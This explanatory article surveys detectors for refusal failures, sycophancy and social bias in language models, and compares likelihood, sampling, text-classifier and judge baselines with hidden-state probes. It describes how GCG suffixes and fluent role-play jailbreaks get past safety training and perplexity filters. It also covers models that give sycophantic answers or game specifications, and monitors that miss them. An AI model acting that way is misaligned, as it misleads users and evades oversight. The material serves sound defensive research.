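# Comparing baseline detectors with mechanism-level methods for finding harmful behaviour in language models

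## What the detectors look for and what they can read

A language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Chat assistants are language models that developers have trained further to hold a conversation and turn down harmful requests. Despite this training, an assistant may still help with something it should have refused, agree with a user who is wrong, or answer from a stereotype. Detectors are programs, mostly far smaller than the model they monitor, that score how likely each prompt or response is to involve harmful behaviour. A company can use these scores to block a prompt, hold back a response or choose which conversations a person should review.

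Detectors differ mainly in the evidence they use. The simplest use only text, while others use the probabilities that the model gives to words, or the activity inside the network. Some researchers build a detector from an account of which internal parts produce the behaviour, then test it against simpler detectors, called baselines. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for refusal failures, sycophancy and social bias, and the detector built on internal structure scored highest in most of their tests. They take the scores as support for the view that these failures are breakdowns in the model's internal organisation. Whether a better score supports that view depends partly on what information each detector had.

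### From prompt to response

Suppose a user types "Write a birthday message for my sister." Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token using information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "sister" comes to depend on "birthday". Each vector a layer computes is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears repeatedly in this literature, has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers.

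At the end of the stack the model converts the hidden state at the latest token, $h$, into probabilities for the next one. It multiplies $h$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and so obtains one raw score (a logit) per token. The softmax function then rescales the logits so that they are positive and sum to 1:

$$z = W_U h, \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

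"Happy" might get a probability of 0.55 and "Dear" 0.20, with the other tokens sharing the rest. The software usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. Because the draw is random, one prompt can lead to different responses. The user sees only the chosen tokens. The probabilities of the others, and all the hidden states, are lost unless someone records them.

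Output-level detectors use the prompt, the finished response, or several responses sampled for the same prompt. Likelihood detectors use the token probabilities. *Prefix Probing* (2025), for example, attaches ready-made agreeing and refusing openings to the prompt and records how probable each is under the model, without letting the model answer. To choose the openings beforehand, its developers average each candidate's log-probability over a small set of harmless prompts and a small set of harmful ones, and look for candidates with a wide gap between the two averages. The harmfulness score for a new prompt comes from the difference in probability between the agreeing and refusing openings.

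Hidden states give a detector far more numbers to work with. Researchers can train a probe, which is a small classifier, on these states to predict a label such as "harmful". *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B that leave the model unchanged and have 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the model's size. Sun and colleagues first pass the hidden states through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each state as a few active features out of many. They then group features that respond to similar inputs into units they call parcels. Their detector uses how strongly the parcels are active during an answer and how their activity varies together.

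The line between probabilities and internal activity can blur. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, take hidden states from partway up the stack and multiply them by $W_U$ there, skipping the remaining layers. This shortcut, the logit lens, yields a provisional next-token distribution at any layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and they compute its entropy:

$$H_t^{(\ell)} = -\sum_v p^{(\ell)}(v)\,\log p^{(\ell)}(v)$$

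Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread across many tokens. The scores track whether entropy tends to rise or fall as the prompt goes on. They resemble likelihood scores, but computing them requires more than the final probabilities.

### Who can read what

A model's developer, or anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines, can record everything on the path. Everyone else gets what the developer's interface returns. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and see outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited views of the inside, such as log-probabilities and activations (their word for hidden states and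 similar internal values). White-box access is full access, so the evaluator can also change the internal states and fine-tune the model towards any objective they choose. The paper is about testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, not scoring single conversations, but the same permissions determine which detectors an outsider can run. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues find that outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

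Companies have a reason to withhold even log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues explain that outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture, including the size of its hidden states.

Papers disagree about what counts as black-box, grey-box or white-box access. *Prefix Probing* describes its method as black-box, although the method needs log-probabilities. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a study of ways to extract facts that researchers had trained models to conceal, defines black-box methods as those that send tokens in and sample tokens out, which would exclude *Prefix Probing*. The same study classes techniques that need activations as white-box, whereas Charnock and colleagues class a limited view of activations as grey-box. It is therefore safer to classify a detector by the data it needs, such as log-probabilities or activations, than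 by the label its developers use.

Even the probabilities may be available only under certain settings. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message to expect from the GPT-5 series, which says that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user obtained them from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, but got an empty list when requesting output in a fixed data format. These are users' reports about one company's interface, which may have changed since, but they show how a likelihood detector that works in a laboratory can be unavailable to a paying customer.

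Research on internal detectors therefore mostly uses open models. Sun and colleagues used Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B, and Nikolenko and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Results from models this small may not hold for the much larger ones most people use.

### The three behaviours, and when a detector looks for them

A refusal failure is a response that complies with a harmful request the model should have refused. Suppose a user asks for a message that would trick a colleague into giving away a password, and the assistant declines. The user then asks for a film scene in which a character sends such a message, and the assistant writes a message that would work just as well outside the film. The second prompt is a jailbreak, an attempt to get round safety training by role-play, altered instructions or a disguised purpose. Refusal failures can also happen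 without a jailbreak. Sun and colleagues found that Gemma2-2B, a base model not yet trained to act as an assistant, refused only 38.3% of the direct harmful requests in the AdvBench test set when they ran it without any intervention.

Sycophancy means shifting an answer or judgement towards what the user seems to want, without a good reason. For example, a model may answer Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia, but Sydney when the user adds "I think it's Sydney". The shift can also affect an opinion, as when a model praises a poem more warmly once the user claims to have written it. Changing an answer because the user has given a sound argument is not sycophancy.

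For social bias, Sun and colleagues use the BBQ benchmark. A question of this kind might describe two colleagues, aged 24 and 71, who start a new job on the same day, and ask which one struggled with the software. A fair response points out that the story doesn't settle this, whereas a biased one picks the older colleague. Researchers decide which responses count as failures in different ways for different behaviours, and this affects what a detector can learn.

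A detector can run before or after the model answers. Prompt-level detectors look for attacks and response-level detectors look for misbehaviour, so what counts as a correct detection differs between them. Nikolenko and colleagues work at the prompt level and do not check whether a prompt leads to a harmful response, which they consider out of scope. Sun and colleagues work at the response level. They compute their features from the tokens of the generated answer, and describe their detector as a classifier of completed responses rather than a monitor that acts before generation.

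If the assistant recognises the disguised request in the film-scene prompt and declines it, a prompt-level detector should still flag the case, but a response-level detector should not. If the model obeys a plainly worded harmful request, the response is a failure even though the prompt may contain no trick to detect. The difference between the two detectors matters even more for the other two behaviours. "I think it's Sydney" and a story about two colleagues are both innocent prompts, so any fault is in the answer. A prompt-level detector could at most estimate the risk of a bad answer.

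A prompt-level detector can stop a harmful response before the model writes any of it. A response-level detector has more information, but by then the model has produced the text, and a system that displays text as the model generates it may already have shown it to the user.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

To act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold and flag every case at or above it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags at that threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. For example, a detector might give three harmful cases scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless cases scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

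| Threshold | Harmful cases flagged | TPR | Harmless cases flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so neither rate falls as you read down the table. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The three harmful and four harmless cases here form twelve such pairs. The harmful case at 0.9 scores higher than all four harmless cases, while the harmful cases at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than all but the harmless case at 0.7. Ten of the twelve pairs are in the right order,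 so AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking; below 0.5, the detector tends to score harmless cases higher than harmful ones.

The detector has an AUROC of 0.83, but an operator who can tolerate no false alarms must set the threshold above 0.7, which catches only one of the three harmful cases. Suppose a second detector gave the harmful cases 0.9, 0.8 and 0.25 and left the harmless scores unchanged. It would still rank ten of the twelve pairs correctly, so its AUROC would also be 0.83, but it would catch two of the three harmful cases with no false alarms. AUROC is the same for both detectors because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose. The practical effect of a given false-alarm rate also depends on how rare harmful cases are.

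Sun and colleagues use AUROC as their main measure of detection, and so do Nikolenko and colleagues, who value it because it describes the ranking without requiring a choice of threshold. *Safety Beyond the Interface* instead reports F1, which combines the TPR with precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Its probes reached an F1 of 99% on the benchmark WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. F1 changes with the threshold: for the seven cases above, the same detector scores 0.67 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.86 at 0.35. It also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless cases. Two detectors therefore can't be ranked by comparing the F1 of one with the AUROC of the other.

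### What a baseline is for

A high score shows that the detector's evidence separates the harmful cases in a test set from the harmless ones, but not why. A baseline tests whether a simpler explanation accounts for the separation. For refusal failure, Sun and colleagues include perplexity among their baselines. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, and some jailbreak prompts are strange strings that no ordinary user would type. If perplexity had matched their own detector, odd wording would have been enough to explain the result, and the account of disrupted internal organisation would have added nothing to detection. For sycophancy, they measure how much the answer tokens attend to the words in which the user states an opinion, to test whether the model gives those words too much weight.

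The researchers gave the baselines the same labels and the same training and test split as their own detector, so differences in score should reflect the evidence each detector uses. The design is sensible, but it does not show whether a weak baseline failed because its evidence was poor or because its designers used that evidence poorly.

Beating a baseline also rules out only the explanation that the baseline tests. Nikolenko and colleagues' best entropy feature is the share of steps along the prompt at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. It reached a mean AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.759 on Gemma-7b. They compared it with other summaries of entropy, such as the mean and the maximum, but list perplexity, prompt length, topic, word choice and hidden-state probes among the baselines they have yet to run. They acknowledge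 that entropy depends on prompt length and tokenization. If the harmful prompts in those test sets are typically shorter than the harmless ones, a word count might separate the two about as well, so the 0.941 is hard to interpret until someone runs that baseline.

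## Baselines that use the output: likelihood, repeated samples and text

### Perplexity and entropy

Likelihood baselines start from how surprising each token is under the model. The surprise of a token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, which is close to 0 for a token the model was almost sure of and grows as the token becomes less probable. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over a text of $n$ tokens:

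$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 11 is what a text would get if the model had 11 equally likely tokens to pick from at every step.

An average can hide a short burst of nonsense. Suppose a prompt has 20 ordinary tokens with a log-probability of −1 each, followed by 5 strange ones at −8. The average is −2.4, so the perplexity of the whole prompt is $e^{2.4}$, or about 11, which is unremarkable. The last five tokens alone have a perplexity of $e^{8}$, or about 2,981. Windowed filters are designed to catch such bursts by computing perplexity over short stretches and looking for a high value in any of them. The window length matters too, because a ten-token window here includes at least five ordinary tokens, so its perplexity is at most $e^{4.5}$, or about 90.

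Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), one of the first automated jailbreaks, is a 2023 attack that adds a suffix to a harmful request and keeps changing the suffix's tokens until the model stops refusing. The resulting suffix is mostly gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas, who built an early perplexity filter, found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a filter on the whole prompt and another on ten-token windows, and both caught every GCG prompt. The threshold was the highest perplexity among the plainly worded harmful requests in AdvBench, so both filters let all of those requests through. That is reasonable if the model can be relied on to refuse plainly worded requests. Perplexity measures how surprising text is, so it detects harmful text only when that text is also unusual.

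Perplexity filters can flag harmless text because it is unusual. In the same tests, the filter flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts from the AlpacaEval set, averaged over models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which tried perplexity on emails that might carry hidden instructions, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic. Attackers can also optimise their prompts to evade the filter. When the optimiser in *Baseline Defenses* also had to keep perplexity low, even with a small weight on that goal, its prompts passed the whole-prompt filter almost every time, though they passed the windowed one less reliably.

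A jailbreak written in fluent English needs no such optimisation. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts used devices such as role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, partly because the paper counts a prompt as a semantic jailbreak only if its perplexity is in the range of ordinary text. The result therefore doesn't measure the share of all jailbreaks that a filter would catch, but it does show that public collections contain many attacks that perplexity can't distinguish from ordinary text.

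Developers now rely more on language models that classify prompts or responses by meaning. Perplexity is still used, mainly as a low-compute check for gibberish and as a baseline in research papers. Newer checks for gibberish include the characters-per-token count in *Broken-Token* (2025).

Perplexity is not a standardised baseline. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that papers on attacks usually compute it with the model under attack, whereas papers on defences more often use one strong model throughout. Papers also differ in which text they score. For refusal failure, Sun and colleagues describe the text as "a prompt or prompt-response sequence". On Llama-3.1-8B, their perplexity baseline reached an AUROC of 0.852 on AdvBench and 0.842 on JBB-Behaviors, a broader set of harmful requests. These scores are high given that plainly worded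 requests should not have unusual perplexity. If the scored text included the response, the scores may be high because stock refusals are very predictable and instructions for a specific task are not. The baseline would then be detecting the wording of refusals rather than strange prompts.

For sycophancy the same name covers a different detector. When a user has suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, Sun and colleagues compute the perplexity of the correct answer ($a$), of the user's answer ($b$) and of the answer the model gave ($c$). A classifier then receives four numbers:

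$$|a-b|, \qquad c, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b), \qquad c-\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ changes none of these features. If the user has suggested Sydney as the capital of Australia, the features don't record whether the model finds Canberra or Sydney more likely, which is the obvious thing to look for. Keeping the sign of $a-b$ would have been easy, and the version for feedback on poems and arguments does include a signed difference. A low score for this baseline is therefore weak evidence that likelihoods carry little information about sycophancy.

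Entropy is the expected surprise of the next token, before the software draws it. Likelihood detectors use the same formula as Nikolenko and colleagues but apply it to the model's final probabilities, so they need no access to hidden states. Suppose the model gives "birthday" a probability of 0.97 after "Happy", and three other words 0.01 each. The entropy is about 0.17. If the software draws one of those three words, the surprise of that token is 4.6, but the entropy is still 0.17. High entropy suggests that the model has many plausible continuations, which may reflect uncertainty about the facts or just several ways to phrase the same thing. An entropy detector should fail whenever the model gives a wrong or harmful answer confidently.

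Summing entropy over a response makes the score depend on length, because a longer response has more terms. Sun and colleagues tested entropy only on hallucination, where a model states something false or unsupported. On the NQ-Open set of factual questions, summed entropy had an AUROC of 0.625 with Llama-3.1-8B, and entropy averaged per token had an AUROC of 0.586. The difference suggests that answer length accounted for some of the higher AUROC. Length could matter more for refusals, which are often much shorter than the answers they replace.

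### First tokens and perturbed prompts

A response's opening words often give away whether the model is refusing. "I'm sorry" usually leads to a refusal and "Sure, here" to an answer, so a detector can look at the probabilities of the first few tokens and skip the rest. The Logits SVM baseline of Sun and colleagues adds up the probability $q_{t,v}$ that each vocabulary item $v$ receives over the first $K$ positions of the response:

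$$z_v = \sum_{t=1}^{K} q_{t,v}$$

A support vector machine, a standard classifier that fits a boundary between two groups of examples, then learns to separate refusals from failures using these totals. The score is evidence of how the response will begin, so the detector should fail when a model opens with a warning and then complies, or opens with "Sure" and then gives only safe advice. For sycophancy and social bias, the first words often don't show whether the response is sycophantic or biased.

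On Llama-3.1-8B this baseline scored 0.486 on AdvBench and 0.570 on JBB-Behaviors, close to chance. This is surprising because the model refused 72.4% of AdvBench requests without any intervention, and those refusals presumably had recognisable openings. One possible cause is that the classifier has too many inputs for the amount of training data. It receives one number for every token in the vocabulary, but five-fold cross-validation on AdvBench's 520 requests leaves only 416 for training in each round. *Prefix Probing* avoids this by comparing a few ready-made openings. The low score may be due more to the classifier than to a lack of information in the first tokens, but checking this would require running a simpler version on the same responses.

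Another family of baselines changes the prompt slightly and checks whether the model's behaviour changes with it. SmoothLLM, originally a defence, makes $N$ copies of a prompt, alters random characters in each, generates a response to every copy and follows the majority. It rests on the fragility of optimised suffixes: altering about 10% of the characters cut the success rate of GCG to below 1% in the original tests. If each altered copy independently breaks the attack with probability $\alpha$, the chance that the majority does so is

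$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With nine copies, the defence works about 90% of the time when $\alpha = 0.7$ but less than 0.1% of the time when $\alpha = 0.1$, because a majority vote makes the more likely result for a single copy even more likely. A role-play jailbreak still works after a few typing errors, so its $\alpha$ is close to zero. Pratap and colleagues found that altering characters even raised the success rate of their fluent jailbreaks.

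To turn SmoothLLM into a detector, Sun and colleagues group the responses to the altered prompts by similarity and use the share in the largest group. A low share is evidence that the behaviour depends on exact wording. But the share is 1 whether the model complies with all five altered copies of a harmful request or refuses them all. AdvBench consists of direct requests with no suffix for the alterations to break, so this baseline's AUROC of 0.485 there with Llama-3.1-8B is unsurprising. Beating a baseline on test cases it doesn't suit is weak evidence for a mechanism-level method.

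### Repeated samples

Sampling several responses to the same prompt shows how consistent the model's behaviour is. Self-consistency began as a way to improve reasoning by sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. As a detector, it groups $M$ responses by meaning and computes the share in the largest group. If three of five responses are "Canberra" and two are "Sydney", the self-consistency is 0.6. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the group shares, which is 0.67 in this example and 0 when all the responses agree.

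Disagreement between repeated samples is evidence that the model is uncertain. SelfCheckGPT, a hallucination detector, assumes that a model will repeat a fact it has learned but vary the details it makes up. The method should fail when the model repeats the same mistake. For example, a sycophantic model that wrongly answers "Sydney" in all five samples has perfect self-consistency. Self-consistency is the share of samples in the largest group that agree, so it gives one score per prompt. If the model refuses a request four times and complies once, all five responses get the same score. SelfCheckGPT avoids this by comparing the response being tested with the other samples.

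Repeated sampling can also reveal failures that a single response would not show. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) drew one to five responses per prompt from distilgpt2, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and a Gemma model. They mixed harmful and harmless prompts from JailbreakBench Behaviors because successful jailbreaks were rare. Two rule-based judges labelled the responses, one based on refusals and the other on harmful or instruction-like content. A prompt counted as a successful jailbreak if any of its responses did.

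The measured success rate rose with the number of samples for every model, most steeply at first, and Luo and Gowda recommend about three responses per prompt. Some of this rise is expected because a prompt counts as jailbroken if any of its responses is harmful. If a model gives a harmful response with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one in $k$ independent tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.1$, that is 10% with one response, 27% with three and 41% with five. The rate was therefore almost certain to rise, but the size of the increase is informative. Labelling errors build up in the same way. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of safe responses as harmful, then with five responses per prompt, nearly 10% of prompts with only safe responses will be counted as jailbroken.

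Luo and Gowda compared two detectors that use only the responses. One counts words, using TF-IDF weights that make a word count for more when it is frequent in a response and rare in the rest of the collection:

$$\text{weight}(w, d) = \text{count of } w \text{ in } d \times \log\frac{\text{number of responses}}{\text{number of responses containing } w}$$

One detector uses logistic regression, which learns a coefficient for each word or phrase and adds up the results into a score. The other, a simplified version of NegBLEURT Forest, measures how much the sampled responses contradict each other and flags outliers. It caught more of the jailbreaks but raised many false alarms, because harmless responses also vary from one sample to the next.

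The paper gives detailed results for the word-count detector on two of the models. These include AUROC and PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against TPR. A random ranking has a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of positive cases.

| Model | Successful jailbreaks | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| distilgpt2 | 16 | 0.702 | 0.180 |
| Gemma | 4 | 0.670 | 0.051 |

About 2% of the Gemma cases were positive, so a PR-AUC of 0.051 is only two or three times what random ranking would give. The AUROC of 0.670 is uncertain because it averages over only four jailbreaks. Moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.25.

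Luo and Gowda also trained the word-count detector on one model's responses and tested it on another's, with three responses per prompt. The best result was an AUROC of 0.95, from training on the smaller Qwen model and testing on the larger. Transfer between the smaller Qwen model and Gemma gave only 0.52 in one direction and 0.60 in the other. A detector trained on distilgpt2 scored 0.82 on Gemma, well above the 0.670 in the table, probably because figures based on so few jailbreaks are unstable. The models are also very small by current standards. The advice to draw several samples should carry over to larger models, but these AUROCs are a poor guide to how well word counts would work on them.

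### What a text classifier learns

A word-count classifier is easy to inspect because anyone can list the words it relies on. Luo and Gowda did this and found no explicitly harm-related term among the 50 features that counted most towards predicting a successful jailbreak. About a third were instructional phrases such as "start by", "here are" and "you should". The phrases that counted most against included "unfortunately" and "can not", as well as words typical of essays, such as "therefore" and "conclusion". Another highly weighted feature, "url_0", appears to be left over from data processing.

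The detector had mostly learned the style of a set of instructions. It gave a high score to a response that refused to write a threatening message and then offered help with the words "here are some resources". It could also miss harmful text written as a story or description. Such cases were common, as only 3 of the 16 successful jailbreaks of distilgpt2 and 1 of the 4 of Gemma contained any of four typical instructional phrases. A good score from a word-count baseline is therefore evidence that style or topic separates the classes in that test set. This is useful to know because a more elaborate detector may be relying on the same difference in style.

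Classifiers built on pretrained language models can use more than individual phrases. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for a platform where medical students interview simulated patients. Six annotators rated each student message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and how far it distracted from the case. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and similar models, which are small language models for analysing text, to predict the four ratings. A second classifier then used the predicted ratings to estimate whether the message was a jailbreak attempt, so a person checking an alert can see which rating caused it.

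On 281 messages from 11 conversations that Nguyen and colleagues held out, the AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 depending on the second classifier. Most of those classifiers had scored around 0.96 in cross-validation on the other 147 conversations. The gap may be partly because the rating models were trained on those 147 conversations, which would make the predicted ratings unusually accurate there. Nguyen and colleagues look for attempts in the user's messages, so their results are weak evidence about detecting harmful responses, but the gap is a reason to distrust any text classifier's score on conversations used to train part of it.

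### Guard models and judges

Guard models are language models trained to screen prompts and responses. Llama Guard, one of the best known, is available with 8 billion parameters, which makes it as large as some of the models in these studies. A judge is a general-purpose language model that is given a task and a response and asked whether the response is harmful or otherwise at fault. In principle, either can recognise a harmful answer whatever its style. The verdict is another model's assessment of the exchange, so it is subject to that model's blind spots.

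*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as judges on 3,010 responses. Each task has one faulty and one acceptable response, so a judge can't do well merely by recognising a dangerous topic. The set has three categories: safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in the task or its scoring instead of solving the problem. For each judge, the paper reports the share of faulty responses it missed (1 minus the TPR) and the share of acceptable responses it flagged (the FPR).

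Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash were among the lowest, while most open models missed a large share. Judges that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Since each judge returned only a yes or no, part of this pattern may reflect each model's tendency to output yes rather than how well it separates the cases. The models are mostly from 2025, and the researchers focused on those costing under $10 per million output tokens, so stronger judges now exist.

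Results also differed by category. Judges missed safety and permission violations least often, and even less often when they had to quote evidence for a verdict, but this requirement also led to many more false alarms. They missed many cases of sycophancy and bias, and raised few false alarms in those categories. Yang and colleagues built many of these cases from mathematics and science questions that a model answered correctly until they added a misleading hint. They suggest that a response influenced by a hint often has no single sentence that shows the influence. A judge that can't solve the problem may also not notice that the answer is wrong.

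Fine-tuning a model to detect faults helped only with faults like those in its training data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, in effect turning it into a guard model. Training on insecure code cut its miss rate for insecure code from 59% to 0, with a false alarm rate of only 3%, but the resulting model missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on sycophancy and bias in question answering produced low miss rates almost everywhere, but the model also flagged between 64% and 93% of acceptable responses. Even after training on the full set of 153,581 examples, the model missed 70% of specification gaming, up from 49% before fine-tuning.

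### Why text is the rival to beat

Despite these error rates, text is the strongest simple alternative to an internal method for response-level detection, because the label that the detectors have to predict usually comes from the text. A person or program reads the request and the response and decides whether the response is a refusal or harmful compliance. A text classifier can read everything the labeller relied on, so it only has to learn to make the same decision.

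Sun and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to label the responses in their experiments. Three people checked a sample of 570 labelled responses without knowing which condition each came from. A detector that used the same model with the same instructions would agree with the labels almost perfectly, but this wouldn't show that it was accurate, because the same model produced the labels. A fair text baseline needs a different judge or labels from people. The example still shows that the text contains much of the information needed to assign the labels.

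Strictly speaking, hidden states add no information that is missing from the text, because the model's weights and the tokens of the prompt and response determine every hidden state. An internal detector can still do better than a small text classifier, because the network has already done much of the interpretation and a probe can pick up the result. It can also need less compute than running a second large model, and some internal detectors can flag a response before it is complete. These are good practical reasons to use an internal detector, but they do not show that the internal account explains the failure.

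The strength of the text baseline depends on the behaviour. A refusal is usually explicit in the text, so even a word count may detect it well. For social bias on the BBQ benchmark, the label depends mostly on which answer option the model picked. Sycophancy is harder to detect from the text because its label also depends on the answer the model would have given without pressure from the user.

Sun and colleagues compared their method with perplexity, first-token probabilities, altered prompts, repeated samples, attention and, for social bias, a probe on hidden states. They did not include a word-count classifier, a guard model or a judge for any of the three behaviours. This omission matters most for refusal failure, where their detector scored above 0.98 on average with both Gemma models. A classifier trained only on the words of the same responses would show how much of that score the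 wording can explain.

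## Hidden-state probes and what makes a method mechanism-level

A linear probe tests whether a network's hidden states separate two groups of examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. It multiplies each number in a hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant $b$, and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

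To train a probe, researchers run the language model on $N$ labelled examples and save the hidden states. With $y = 1$ for harmful and $y = 0$ for harmless, they then adjust $w$ and $b$ to make this loss small:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

The loss grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong. Only $w$ and $b$ change, so the language model behaves as before.

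Difference-in-means is an even simpler method that needs no optimisation. It sets $w$ to the average hidden state of the harmful examples minus the average of the harmless ones. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (3, 1) and a harmless average of (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so a new state of (2.5, 4) scores 5. The second number has no effect because its average is the same in both groups.

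A text has one hidden state per token, so whoever builds the probe must also decide how to combine them. Common choices are to use only the last token, average over all tokens, or take the highest score of any token.

If a probe does well on new examples, a weighted sum of the hidden state is enough to recover the label, but the network may not use that information. Hidden states also encode topic, language and style, so if most of the harmful training examples were in French, the probe could score well by detecting French. Even a probe that does detect harmfulness may rely on information that later layers don't use. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security), Liu, He and colleagues acknowledge that probes may pick up features that merely correlate with harm. They treat their probes' AUROC as a sign that the classes are separable, and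 do not claim that the model uses those features to generate its response.

### A probe against language-model monitors

Probes can be useful without explaining anything. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses them to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. High stakes are a property of the situation, so these probes are not designed to detect faulty responses.

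GPT-4o wrote the training examples. When the researchers asked for them directly, the examples relied too much on particular words, so they had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write messages for each in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also used a word-count classifier to remove examples whose label could be guessed from words such as "minor" or "trivial". Without this filter, the probe might have learned to detect little more than those words.

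McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six datasets unlike the training set, including medical dialogues, mental health texts and conversations involving software tools. Their chosen probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development portions of these datasets. On the test portions, it performed about as well as fine-tuned language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Larger models prompted without fine-tuning, such as Gemma-3-27B, ranked the cases better. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

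GPT-4o also labelled the test sets. The researchers checked some of its labels by hand and found close agreement, but a probe trained on GPT-4o's high-stakes labels may still have had an advantage over monitors that were given only instructions.

The probe's main advantage is that it needs little compute. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that it uses about six orders of magnitude less than a language-model monitor, provided that someone is already running the monitored model and its hidden states are available without extra compute. A rough count gives a similar figure. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe needs about 8,000 operations per token, whereas a monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion. They suggest using the probe as a first filter and sending uncertain cases to a larger model. For the same amount of compute, this combination did better than either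 detector alone. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe will run also improved it significantly.

### Combining layers: SIREN and Sentinel

Two more recent detectors combine information from several layers. SIREN, which Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, developed as an alternative to guard models, first averages the hidden states over all tokens and trains a linear probe at every layer. The training penalises large weights, which pushes many of them to zero. SIREN keeps the numbers with the largest remaining weights and calls them "safety neurons". It then scales each layer's neurons by how well that layer's probe did on validation data:

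$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{f_\ell - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the F1 of the probe at layer $\ell$, so the best layer gets a weight of 1 and the worst gets 0. A small neural network turns the combined numbers into a classification.

Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models that other developers had fine-tuned from the same base models. The table gives the average F1, in percent, over seven sets of prompts and responses.

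| Base model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

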